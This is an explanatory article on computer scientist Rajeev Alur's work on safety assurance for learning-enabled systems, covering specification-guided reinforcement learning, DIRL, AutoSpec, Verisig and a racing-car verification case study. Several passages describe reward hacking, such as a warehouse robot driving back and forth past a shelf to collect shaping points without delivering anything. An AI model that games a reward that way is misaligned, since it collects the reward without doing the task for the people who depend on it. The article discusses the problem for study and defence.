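# Rajeev Alur's views on assuring the safety of autonomous systems that learn

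## Rajeev Alur and the record of his views

Rajeev Alur is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He works in formal methods, a field that uses mathematics to specify what a computer system must do and to check whether it does it. For most of his career he studied systems that people had designed in full, such as communication protocols, programs and the control software of cars and aircraft. Robots, driverless cars and medical devices now include neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and which nobody can read line by line. For uses where a failure can injure someone, Alur writes on his homepage, "we need guarantees regarding their safety". Most of his recent talks and papers are about what kind of guarantee is possible for a machine that has learned part of its behaviour, and how to get it.

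### From timed automata to trustworthy AI

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Alur finished his doctorate at Stanford in 1991 with a thesis on the automatic verification of real-time systems, worked at Bell Laboratories until 1997 and then moved to Penn. He became known for extending model checking to real-time systems with David Dill, one of his two thesis advisers. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of a system can reach and checks the model against a requirement, such as that a communication protocol never gets stuck. The classical method needs a finite number of states, so it can't handle a timer, which can show infinitely many values.

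Alur and Dill's timed automaton is a finite machine with timers attached. They found that the timers' infinitely many possible readings can be sorted into a finite number of groups without losing anything that matters to the check. If the machine's rules compare a single timer only with whole seconds, readings of 2.3 and 2.4 permit the same next moves, so the checker needs to look at only one of them. Alur won the 2024 Knuth Prize for contributions to the foundations of computer science, and the prize committee puts this work first in SIGACT's official citation, *2024 Knuth Prize*. The committee also credits him and Thomas Henzinger with hybrid automata, models in which software switches between modes while physical quantities such as speed or temperature change smoothly.

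A robot steered by a neural network is also a hybrid system, with the network replacing the control software. Much of Alur's work since about 2019 reads as an attempt to keep asking the old question of whether such a system can ever reach a bad state.

When he won the prize, Alur described his motive more broadly. He said in the ASSET Center's *Rajeev Alur Receives the 2024 Donald E. Knuth Prize for Outstanding Contributions* that AI is becoming a key component of computer systems, and that the new challenge is to "ensure that society can trust such systems", which would motivate his research from then on. Alur has directed ASSET ("AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable, and Trustworthy"), a center at Penn, since it started in the summer of 2022. Another of the center's announcements quotes him as saying that what makes an AI system trustworthy depends on who needs to trust it. This view fits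 a little uneasily with his technical work, because a mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of who reads it, while a patient or a passenger may want something other than a proof.

### A robot in a warehouse

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial that Alur co-wrote, illustrates the vocabulary of this work with a warehouse robot that has to reach a target location without hitting any obstacle. The robot's state is its position, a pair of coordinates (x, y), and its action is a velocity. Because wheels slip and motors are imprecise, the same action from the same place can have different results. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing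 in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A run is one sequence of states and actions.

A formal specification is a statement in a logic with exact meaning that fixes which behaviours count as correct. Let g stand for being at the target and o for being at an obstacle. The task is then

Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". "Eventually" and "Always" are operators of temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. Every run either satisfies the formula or does not. A robot that drives round the shelves to the target satisfies it; one that clips a shelf on the way fails, even if it arrives. A robot that never moves keeps the "Always" half perfectly and still fails, since it never gets anywhere. The form carries over to other tasks. In a project summary with the same title, the ASSET Center's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the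 formula for a cooking robot is "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)".

The usual way to teach the robot is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Somebody has to supply a reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each state and action: so many points for arriving, so many off for a collision. What comes out of training is a policy, the rule by which the robot picks its next action, and nowadays the policy is often a neural network. In specification-guided RL the user supplies the formula φ in place of the rewards, and the aim is the policy π with the highest value of

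J^φ(π) = the probability that a run under π satisfies φ.

A policy that brings the robot safely to the target in half of its runs has a value of 0.5. The tutorial favors this set-up because a user writing a reward function has to decide at the same time what the task is and which hints will help the robot learn it.

None of this proves anything about the finished robot. A policy may do well in ten thousand simulated runs and still fail in one corner of the warehouse. Formal verification, which Jothimurugan and colleagues call "orthogonal" to their subject, means proving mathematically that a model of the system satisfies the specification. In runtime monitoring, a program checks the robot's behaviour against the specification while the robot is working. The same formula can serve as a training target, a property to prove or the trigger for an alarm, but an argument for one use does not automatically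 apply to the others.

The robot is a learning-enabled system because at least one of its components, here the policy, is trained on data. It is also a closed-loop system, meaning a controller together with the physical process it acts on and senses. The network chooses a velocity, the robot moves, sensors pick up the new position, and the network chooses again. A tiny steering error is harmless once, but over two hundred rounds such errors may add up and send the robot into a shelf, so checking the network on single inputs is not enough. Any proof also applies only to the model, so it does not cover a pallet left where the model has open floor.

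### Whose words they are

Alur's position is scattered over slides, lecture abstracts, press statements and papers with several authors, and these deserve unequal weight.

The most direct source is *Learning Symbols for Trustworthy AI* (Alur, 2025), the slide deck of a lecture from August 2025. In a sentence labeled "Claim", Alur says that explicit symbolic representations inside neural architectures help with accuracy, reasoning, explainability and verifiability, "and thus, trust". His is the only name on the title slide, so the claim is clearly his. But the slides are compressed and leave out any qualifications he may have made aloud.

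Two months earlier, on 26 June 2025, he had given a distinguished lecture at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of academic computer science. The event page, NSF's *Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2025), has an abstract and a biography but no transcript. The evidence for what he said is therefore the one-paragraph abstract, supplemented by the August slides on the same theme. The abstract of his lecture at IIT Kanpur, where he took his first degree, repeats much of the NSF abstract nearly word for word, so the two are better counted as one statement.

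His press statements are personal but short, and he made them on festive occasions. They are good evidence of what he cares about, but not of what he thinks is technically possible. Their wording is also not entirely reliable. The prize statement published by Penn CIS, his department, refers to "my research going forward", while the ASSET Center's version says "my research in trustworthy AI going forward". Someone edited at least one of them, though the meaning is much the same.

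It is hard to tell which views in co-written work are Alur's own. In Penn Engineering's project description *Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI* (October 2025), Alur and his colleague Mayur Naik jointly criticise the industry's reliance on more data and larger models, which in their view does not guarantee reliability. Alur wrote the RL tutorial with Kishor Jothimurugan, Suguman Bansal and Osbert Bastani. In February 2026 the four published a fuller version, also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists at large. Alur has lectured on the subject under the same title, so one can safely say that he endorses the approach. It is less safe to attribute particular sentences or caveats to him, such as the admission that a logical specification adds little when the task is simply to reach one hard-to-reach place.

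The workshop report needs the most care in attributing views to Alur. On 26 February 2025 he organised and hosted a day-long meeting at Penn for researchers with grants from NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, along with specialists in machine learning theory and language models. More than seventy people took part, split into four working groups on defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. Alur and the four discussion leads wrote up the results in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), and they present its main chapters as summaries of what the groups discussed. The report's claim that a model should count as unsafe if it gives a correct prediction for the wrong reasons therefore comes from those discussions, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Alur's.

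The executive summary and the introduction reflect Alur's own views more closely. The statement that state-of-the-art models "can make occasional mistakes on even simple problems" appears in both the introduction and the abstract of his NSF lecture. The shared wording suggests that Alur drafted that passage of the introduction, but it is only a hint, because four other people also signed the text.

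Alur's latest statement in his own name is his report on the 2026 Federated Logic Conference (FLoC), which Vardi (2026) circulated on 2 August in *A message regarding FLoC and SIGLOG*. Alur was general chair of FLoC, a gathering of ten logic conferences that drew 2,100 registrants to Lisbon in July. He singles out a growing "synergy between logic and AI", in which generative AI is making formal verification viable at large scale and formal methods are making AI-enabled systems more trustworthy. This is a single sentence, without examples, from a chair praising his own conference. He also doesn't specify what can now be verified at scale. He may mean only that AI helps prove ordinary software correct, which is different from proving something about a large neural network.

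### Changing themes and missing topics

Judging by their titles, Alur's talks moved between 2020 and 2025 from checking learned controllers towards building learned systems in another way. In January 2020 he gave a keynote, *Model Checking for Safe Autonomy* (2020), at the verification conference VMCAI. In July 2022 he gave a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, *Safety verification of neural-network-based controllers* (2022); he and colleagues had by then built Verisig, a tool for that purpose. Early in 2023 he and three co-authors taught a tutorial on specification-guided reinforcement learning (RL) at AAAI, a large AI conference. He lectured on the subject three times in 2024, ending with the Knuth Prize Lecture in October. In 2025 he spoke about neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols and programs or logical rules, in Japan in January, at the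 New Jersey Institute of Technology in February and at NSF in June. He seems to have added interests without dropping the old ones. His CV lists a keynote on formal verification for safe autonomy directly before the first RL lecture of 2024, and the RL tutorial came out in print in 2025 and 2026, after his lectures had turned to neurosymbolic systems.

Alur gives no view in these talks, statements and papers on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, or on what laws governments should pass about it. Both subjects take up much of the public argument about AI, but the sources include no long interview in which somebody might have asked him about them. His silence does not show that he thinks the dangers are small or that he opposes regulation.

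Alur comes closest to discussing policy in the executive summary of the workshop report, where he and his colleagues argue that safety is hard to make money from, so the AI industry gives it less priority, which makes it a worthwhile subject for government-funded academic research. Two slides from an August 2025 lecture address the longer-term future of AI. Under the heading "The Great (Philosophical) Debate", Alur asks whether foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current chatbots, are on track to become artificial general intelligence. On the next slide, headed "A Tangible Research Question", he asks what advances would let people trust an AI system's recommendations enough to act on them, and he spends the rest of the lecture on trust.

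## Formal specifications in place of hand-written rewards

Alur's most developed proposal for making learned systems trustworthy starts before training, when somebody has to tell the machine what to do. If the warehouse robot's job is to carry boxes, whoever writes its reward function must decide whether it earns points for every box or only after several, and how many it loses for a collision. Jothimurugan and colleagues write that a robot that earns points only for avoiding obstacles may never move, while one that earns too much for deliveries may take dangerous shortcuts.

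### The case against writing rewards by hand

The tutorial's objection to mixing the task with hints for learning it matters because the two can conflict. Adding such hints is called reward shaping. To speed up training, a designer might add a point whenever the robot comes within a metre of the right shelf. The robot may then earn more points by driving back and forth past the shelf than by delivering anything. Collecting the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. The ASSET Center says in its project summary that reward engineering "requires expertise and is error prone".

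With a formula, the user states only the task, and can build long tasks out of short ones. "Go to t, then come back to s" is simply

Eventually t ; Eventually s

where the semicolon means "and after that". An ordinary reward function can't represent this errand, because it depends only on the current state and action. Halfway down the corridor the robot should drive one way if it hasn't yet been to t and the other way if it has, and its position doesn't show which. Memory cures this defect, though. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that keeps track of what the robot has done so far and adjusts the rewards accordingly. The corridor is therefore an argument against memoryless rewards only.

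In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) give two more reasons for using logic. First, anyone can check the finished policy against the formula, regardless of how it was trained. Second, the learning algorithm has the whole formula from the start, so it can use the formula's structure to split up the work, whereas it discovers rewards only by exploring.

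These methods still use rewards. In much of this research, a program compiles the formula into a reward function, which a standard RL algorithm then maximises. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial from Imperial College London by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), lists "rewards with formal semantics" among the things a safe system should have, which describes the approach rather well. The translation has to ensure that the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula, and it may not.

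### When the worse policy earns more

The tutorial's main example has four states. The robot starts in s0 and should eventually reach s1. Action a1 takes it to s1 or to a dead end, s3, with probability 0.5 each. Action a2 takes it to a waiting room, s2, which it leaves for s1 with probability ε at each step. The robot stays in s1 or s3 once it gets there.

Policy 1 chooses a1 and succeeds half the time. Policy 2 chooses a2 and always succeeds in the end, for any nonzero ε, however small. Policy 2 is better under the formula "Eventually s1", with a value of 1 against 0.5.

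Now give the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends in s1. Over an endless run these rewards would add up to infinity, so RL usually multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A run that reaches s1 after one step earns γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1−γ). Policy 1 gets this half the time, so on average it earns

γ / (2(1−γ)).

Policy 2 spends k extra steps in the waiting room with probability (1−ε)^k ε, and then earns γ^(k+2)/(1−γ). Summing over all k gives

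εγ² / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γε)].

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, policy 1 has an expected discounted reward of 4.5 and policy 2 about 2.8. An RL algorithm that maximizes this reward will therefore pick policy 1, even though it fails half the time.

Setting the two expressions equal shows where the order flips. The common factor γ/(1−γ) cancels, which leaves 2γε = 1−γ+γε, and so

ε = (1−γ)/γ.

Policy 1 earns more when ε is below this threshold, which is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.01, which fixes the example, but policy 1 earns more again in a waiting room with ε = 0.005. The threshold is above zero for every γ below 1, so whatever discount factor the designer fixes in advance, policy 1 earns more in some slow enough waiting room. A designer who knew ε could choose any γ above 1/(1+ε), but ε is one of the transition probabilities the robot has to learn.

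Alur and his co-authors proved in 2021 that for "eventually" goals no discounted reward works in every environment, even one that depends on the robot's entire history. They start with a building where one action is certain to reach the goal and the other leaves the robot waiting forever. Any reward that works must favour the first action by some margin. Discounting makes everything after a certain number of steps count for almost nothing, so they then change the building slightly. The first action now occasionally fails, and the waiting room has an exit to the goal that almost never opens within those early steps. The first action still earns more, by nearly the same margin, but only waiting is now certain to reach the goal.

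The theorem shows that the two measures differ, but which one better describes the task depends on the user, so policy 1 is not necessarily worse. A discount factor makes later arrival count for less, which may suit a user with an urgent parcel who doesn't want to wait an average of twenty steps in s2. "Eventually s1" counts arrival in full however late it comes. Alur has worked on a compromise. Jothimurugan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper of his on discounted temporal logic, in which early events count for more than late ones. This logic translates directly into discounted rewards.

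Another solution is to drop discounting and use the average reward per step over an endless run. In the example, a run that reaches s1 then has an average of 1, no matter how late it arrives, so policy 1 scores 0.5 and policy 2 scores 1, which matches the formula. Alur and colleagues showed that average rewards with memory work in general for reaching a goal and for staying safe. They left open whether the same is possible for every formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard temporal logic, which can also express goals such as visiting a place infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that it is, using reward machines. This is a good defence of rewards, because it means that they can represent any LTL task once they have memory and no discount. But average rewards, like formulas, are not robust,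 since a tiny error about the environment can turn the best policy into a useless one.

### What a learner cannot promise

That fragility also keeps algorithms that learn directly from the formula from meeting the usual standard for learning algorithms, a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. The user picks a tolerance and a failure probability δ, say 0.1 for each. There must then be a number of samples after which, with probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm's policy is within the tolerance of the best possible one. That number may depend on how many states and actions there are, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards, but none exist for "Eventually s1".

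To see why, imagine a robot in a room next to a second room, which it can enter but not leave. One of the two rooms has a hatch to the target that opens with a tiny probability x at each step. The robot should stay put if the hatch is in the first room and move if it is in the second. If it chooses correctly, it is certain to reach the target eventually, but if it chooses wrongly, it can never reach it.

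Suppose an algorithm promises a good policy nine times out of ten after a million samples. Set x to one in a hundred million. In about 99% of training runs the algorithm never sees a hatch open, so it has the same evidence in both buildings and no basis for treating them differently. No single policy is close to the best in both, so in at least one of them the algorithm must fail about half the time. (The tutorial's sketch of this proof takes δ above 0.9, which by its own definition would permit nine failures in ten and spoil the argument. The 2021 proof uses 0.1.)

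It is unclear how much this result matters in a real warehouse, since the proof needs a hatch that may open once in a hundred million steps and a user willing to wait for it. If the designer can say, for example, that every possible outcome has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on each try, that bound determines how long the learner must explore, and PAC algorithms become possible again. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* describes another approach, which splits an endless task into finite ones, trains a policy for each and formally verifies that the combination satisfies the whole specification.

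Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. For example, "reach the target within 500 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the target" is not.

### Setting a deadline

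Alur and his co-authors therefore turn to tasks with a deadline, which they consider sufficient for most practical purposes. Translating a formula into rewards is almost trivial with a fixed horizon H. The learner receives a reward of 1 after H steps if the run has satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of success, so the PAC guarantees for rewards apply here too.

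The deadline also determines which of the two policies is better. Within H steps, policy 2 gets H−1 chances to leave the waiting room, so it succeeds with probability 1−(1−ε)^(H−1). For ε = 0.05, this passes 0.5 at H = 15. A user who allows ten steps should prefer policy 1, while one who allows a hundred should prefer policy 2, which then succeeds more than 99% of the time. The specification now includes how long the user is willing to wait, expressed as a number of steps that anybody can understand.

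But a robot that gets its only feedback after H steps learns very slowly, because it starts by moving at random and may take a long time to complete the task and earn any reward. The usual remedy is a denser reward, such as minus the distance to the target, which rises with every step in the right direction. This is reward shaping again, and it can still mislead the robot if there is a wall between it and the target. Now, though, the formula remains the measure of success, so a misleading reward will show up as a low satisfaction rate instead of passing for good performance.

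### SPECTRL and DIRL

The group's practical answer has two parts, a small specification language called SPECTRL and a learning algorithm called DIRL, short for Dijkstra-guided RL. SPECTRL has four constructions. "Eventually p" means reaching a region p before the deadline, and "φ Ensuring p" means doing φ without ever leaving p. "φ1 ; φ2" means doing one task after another, and "φ1 or φ2" leaves the choice to the robot. With C, E and X as places in the warehouse and O as the obstacles, a user can write

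((Eventually X or Eventually E) ; Eventually C) Ensuring ¬O.

In the tutorial's warehouse, the robot must go to X or E and then to C, avoiding obstacles throughout. There is no direct way from E to C. Reaching either X or E completes the first half of the task, so an ordinary RL algorithm may learn to visit E and then get stuck.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) presented DIRL in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. It avoids the trap by alternating between planning and learning. DIRL first converts the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region, here the starting area A and the places X, E and C, and each edge is a subtask, such as getting from A to X without touching an obstacle. Every path from A to C is a way of satisfying the formula.

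The algorithm then trains a separate neural network for each edge it needs, using a reward built for that subtask alone, and estimates the network's probability of success, p, from simulated runs. It gives the edge a weight of −log p. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities.

Suppose the networks for A→X and A→E succeed 90% and 95% of the time. DIRL processes E first because the network for reaching it has the higher success rate. It trains a network for E→C, which succeeds 10% of the time. It then processes X and trains a network for X→C, which succeeds 80% of the time. The route through X succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the route through E with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, so DIRL returns the route through X. DIRL processes vertices in the same order as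 Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for shortest paths, but it has to train a network for each edge to find the success rate that determines the edge's length.

This order also gives DIRL realistic starting points for training. The network for X→C needs practice from where the robot will actually enter X, which may always be the same door. DIRL has already trained a network that gets the robot to X, so it can run that network first and start the practice wherever the robot arrives.

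Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the finished policy satisfies the formula with a probability of at least the product of the success rates along the path. In practice those rates are estimated from simulation, so the bound is only as accurate as the estimates. The policy also may not be the best one. DIRL commits to a single route, while an optimal policy might choose the route based on where the robot is within a region. The edge costs also depend on how the robot arrived, which violates an assumption of Dijkstra's algorithm and makes it only a reasonable heuristic. Training a neural network on a subtask may also fail to find the best policy for it. The group gave up the optimality that made the finite-horizon theory attractive to get an algorithm that learns in a reasonable time.

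The team tested DIRL in a simulated building of sixteen rooms, using five specifications of increasing length. DIRL learned all five, while no rival method succeeded beyond the second. The number of samples DIRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. In a simulated pick-and-place task, DIRL trained a robot arm to grasp a block on a table and move it to a given point, using fewer than 400,000 samples. The arm's state has 25 dimensions, compared with the warehouse robot's two coordinates.

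These experiments are better evidence for splitting up a task than for replacing hand-written rewards with logic. They compared DIRL with other methods for learning from specifications or subgoals, two of which used reward machines that the team had written by hand. None used an ordinary reward function that an expert had tuned for the job. The team attributes the failure of the reward-machine methods mainly to their lack of high-level planning. DIRL also assumes that training can restart from any state the robot has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but awkward with a real arm and block. The team suggests running the policies learned so far to return to such a state, though this takes extra steps.

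### Wrong and incomplete formulas

If a robot is supposed to carry a box to a target, the specification "reach the target and avoid obstacles" is incomplete because it doesn't mention the box. A robot that drops the box at the start and drives on empty satisfies the formula on every run. Requiring the robot to hold the box until it arrives fixes this, but somebody has to think of that condition, just as somebody has to think of the right penalty in a reward function. Jothimurugan and colleagues say a main caveat is that the user must supply an appropriate specification. It seems plausible that the gap is easier to spot in a one-line formula than in a set of numerical weights, but they offer no experiment comparing the mistakes people make when writing each.

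A formula can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must pass through a middle region to reach a goal. Part of that region is a trap it can't escape. The formula is satisfiable because the robot can cross elsewhere in the region, but it doesn't mark the trap, and a network that often starts in the trap learns badly.

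Their program, AutoSpec, works on the same kind of abstract graph as DIRL. When the network for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec looks at sampled runs and tries four repairs in turn. The first shrinks the target region to the part the robot actually reaches and removes from the safe area the places where runs went wrong. If that fails, AutoSpec adds a waypoint. The third repair cuts bad starting points, such as the trap, out of the region where the edge begins, and the fourth looks for another route through the graph. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the new formula also satisfies the old one, so the repairs never loosen the user's demands.

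This guarantee doesn't help with the dropped box. AutoSpec repairs formulas that are too hard to learn, and it steps in when the robot fails to satisfy one. The box formula is too easy, because the robot can satisfy it without holding the box, and dropping the box makes the task easier.

AutoSpec also weakens the claim that logic keeps the task separate from the hints, because waypoints are hints and here they end up in the specification. Ambadkar (2026), in a thesis summary also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, writes that refining formulas by hand "undermines the promise of specification-guided methods to reduce engineering effort". DIRL's own pick-and-place formula also mixes task and hints. It requires the gripper to approach the block, hold it, lift it, and then have it at the goal, in that order. A user who just wants the block moved cares only about the last step.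 The other three are hints about how to get there, though they are at least visible and have a definite meaning. An arm that slid the block across the table to the right spot would not satisfy the formula.

Every method in this family also needs a test for each basic term in the formula. The test for "at the target" compares two coordinates. The ASSET Center's cooking robot needs a test for "cooked pasta", which is harder, especially if the robot has only a camera. Alur co-leads a project on robots that learn from vision, which Jayaraman (2025) presented in *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners*. Its example is a graph of landmarks for stacking blocks: grasp one block, grasp the other, blocks stacked. If a neural network has to classify an image to determine whether the blocks are stacked, the formula keeps its exact meaning, but a run can pass because the network misclassified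 the image. The tutorial lists raw perceptual input as future work.

Nobody can write down a predicate for goals such as a comfortable ride or a polite answer, though most people can say which of two rides was more comfortable. Chatbot developers train a reward function on human preferences of this kind, and for such goals that is a better starting point than a formula. Learning the reward brings back the risk of reward hacking, since the learned reward only approximates what people want. A driverless car could use both, with a formula for staying clear of pedestrians and a learned reward for how gently it brakes.

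## What verification can prove about systems with neural networks

DIRL estimates how often a trained robot satisfies its formula, but it doesn't prove that the robot always will. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several approaches to such proofs. Some researchers replace the network with a simpler program that is easier to check. Others construct barrier functions, which keep the system from breaking the specification during operation. Alur's group computes the set of states the system can reach.

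Alur's goal, as he wrote in *Safety autonomy* (2020), is to verify the safety of "closed-loop systems with controllers based on learning algorithms". A proof about the network alone wouldn't rule out a car crash, which also depends on the car's speed, its position and how sharply it can turn. In the abstract for a talk in Austria that the organisers cancelled in March 2020, Alur described a plan to train the controller in simulation, verify it with a tool called Verisig, and try it on a real car.

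### How Verisig works

By 2018, some tools could compute the reachable states of hybrid systems, and others could check neural networks. The network tools worked with constraints made of straight-line pieces, which can't describe most physical motion. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), which Alur co-wrote, avoided this limitation by turning the network into a hybrid system.

The method relies on a property of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. In a sigmoid network, each neuron forms a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)). Now introduce an artificial time t and let g(t) = σ(tx). At t = 0, g is 0.5 for any x, and at t = 1 it equals the neuron's output. In between it obeys

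dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g).

For x = 1, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. The neuron's output is therefore the final value of the solution to a simple differential equation, which a hybrid-system tool can handle.

Each layer of the network becomes a mode. Its neurons' equations run from t = 0 to t = 1, and then the system jumps to the next mode, where it computes new weighted sums and resets every g to 0.5. The conversion is exact. In the paper's small example, one input lies between 2 and 3, the other lies between 1 and 2, and the output is

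u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

All the weights are positive, so u is lowest when both inputs are lowest and highest when both are highest. This gives a range from about 5.69 to 6.49. This shortcut doesn't work for a network with hundreds of neurons and weights of both signs, so software must compute the range.

Verisig then joins the converted network to a model of the physical process. A program called Flow* starts from a set of initial states and follows it forward in time. For most nonlinear systems it can't compute the reachable sets exactly, so it encloses them in larger ones. If these larger sets never touch the unsafe states, the system is safe whichever initial state it starts from. If they do, the system may really be unsafe, or the enclosure may be too loose. The user can then split the initial set into smaller pieces and try again.

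The team first tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. By the usual definition, a controller solves the task if it earns an average reward of at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that their controller would earn at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. Verisig proved this for twelve intervals covering −0.59 to −0.4, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each, but failed on the remaining interval, from −0.6 to −0.59. The team then found that a car starting at exactly −0.6 earns only 88, a shortfall that an average over random starts could easily hide.

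### The racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, again including Alur, chose a much harder system in *Case Study* (2019). It was the F1/10, a small racing car, driving through hallways with right-angle turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second. The car's neural network received only distances from LiDAR, a sensor that measures them with laser beams, here using up to 1,081 per scan. The network turned these distances into a steering angle ten times a second.

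The team trained the networks with a hand-written reward of 10 points for each step without a crash, minus 100 for a crash, and a small penalty for sharp steering. The steering penalty was partly meant to produce smoother networks, which are easier to verify. The team had to switch it off during turns so that training wouldn't settle on a poor solution. Alur's work on specifications is meant to spare people this sort of adjustment. The property to prove was separate from the reward. A car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take one turn.

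Twelve of the networks used 21 rays, and Verisig verified seven of them. Four ran out of time and one crashed the software. Each slice of the starting strip took 1 to 2.5 hours on average, and each strip needed at least 40 slices. With 41 rays, Verisig handled one of two networks, but 2 of the 100 slices hadn't finished after 24 hours, so the proof has gaps. Neither network with 61 rays finished. The team reports a limit of around 40 rays, which is less than 4% of a full scan.

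The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time, and the LiDAR model took most of the rest. Near a corner, a ray may hit any of four walls depending on exactly where the car is. Verisig must check each possible combination separately, so the work grows exponentially with the number of rays. Rays that run almost parallel to a wall make verification harder still, since a tiny change in the car's heading greatly changes their length.

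Then the team tested each of the twelve 21-ray controllers ten times on the car in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, but only 76 were safe with the surfaces uncovered. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the LiDAR registers open space where there is a wall, and the model did not include reflections. One verified controller completed none of its ten runs, and another completed two.

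The proofs were still correct, since they applied to a hallway without reflections, but they were of little help in choosing a controller. In the covered hallway, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs (67%) and the unverified ones in 29 of 50 (58%). The training algorithm mattered far more. In the uncovered hallway, six controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, while six trained with an older algorithm, DDPG, were safe in 22 of 60. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as "strongly correlated" with safe performance in the covered hallway, but controllers did about equally well there whether or not Verisig had verified them. The samples are small, and a controller that Verisig ran out of time to verify may still be safe.

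Adding reflections to the model made it more realistic but left the team with no safe controller to verify. They simulated reflections by deleting five rays near the turn, and the simulated cars crashed much as the real ones had. One verified DDPG controller was safe in only 24% of these simulations, and the team couldn't train any network that coped with the missing rays.

### Longer drives and larger networks

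Ivanov and colleagues suggested using assume-guarantee reasoning, which works like mathematical induction, to cover drives longer than seven seconds. If someone proves that a car entering a turn anywhere in a certain strip leaves it in the corresponding strip of the next hallway, the car can take any number of such turns safely, and nobody has to compute a long run. DIRL splits up training in a similar way. Alur's group later published a paper on the compositional learning and verification of neural network controllers, along with an improved tool, Verisig 2.0. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) cites both.

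Another group's work suggests how much time splitting a proof can save. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) checks whether a set of states is inductive, meaning that one step from any state in the set stays in the set. Checking the network and the physical process together took about a minute for the smallest controllers and more than an hour for the larger ones. Checking them separately took a couple of seconds, even with two layers of 1,024 neurons. For one controller, the method showed that the set was not inductive, so that set can't be used to prove the controller safe, although it may still be safe.

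Since then, tools for checking neural networks in isolation have advanced a good deal. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen tools competed that year. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and supports image networks and transformers, the architecture behind chatbots. By comparison, Verisig's racing networks had about 250 neurons. Even so, the organisers write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

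Most of this progress is also on the easier half of Alur's problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a tool description that distinguishes open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs for a given set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which checks a system that the network controls. The competition is about open-loop verification. A much faster network checker would have saved the racing-car team perhaps a tenth of its time.

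Even an open-loop proof is about an idealised network, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that the result for a case very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

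### Four kinds of assurance

In *Science of Safe AI*, the report on the 2025 NSF workshop, the working group on safety analysis compares proof with its alternatives.

Worst-case proof gives the strongest assurance because it covers even the most extreme situations that the model allows. The group objected that it scales badly and needs assumptions about the environment, which can fail, as in the case of the uncovered hallway. It is also hard to apply to properties that have no mathematical form, such as whether a picture contains a pedestrian. Some participants also worried that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases may become so cautious that it is less safe, like a car that brakes hard for every shadow.

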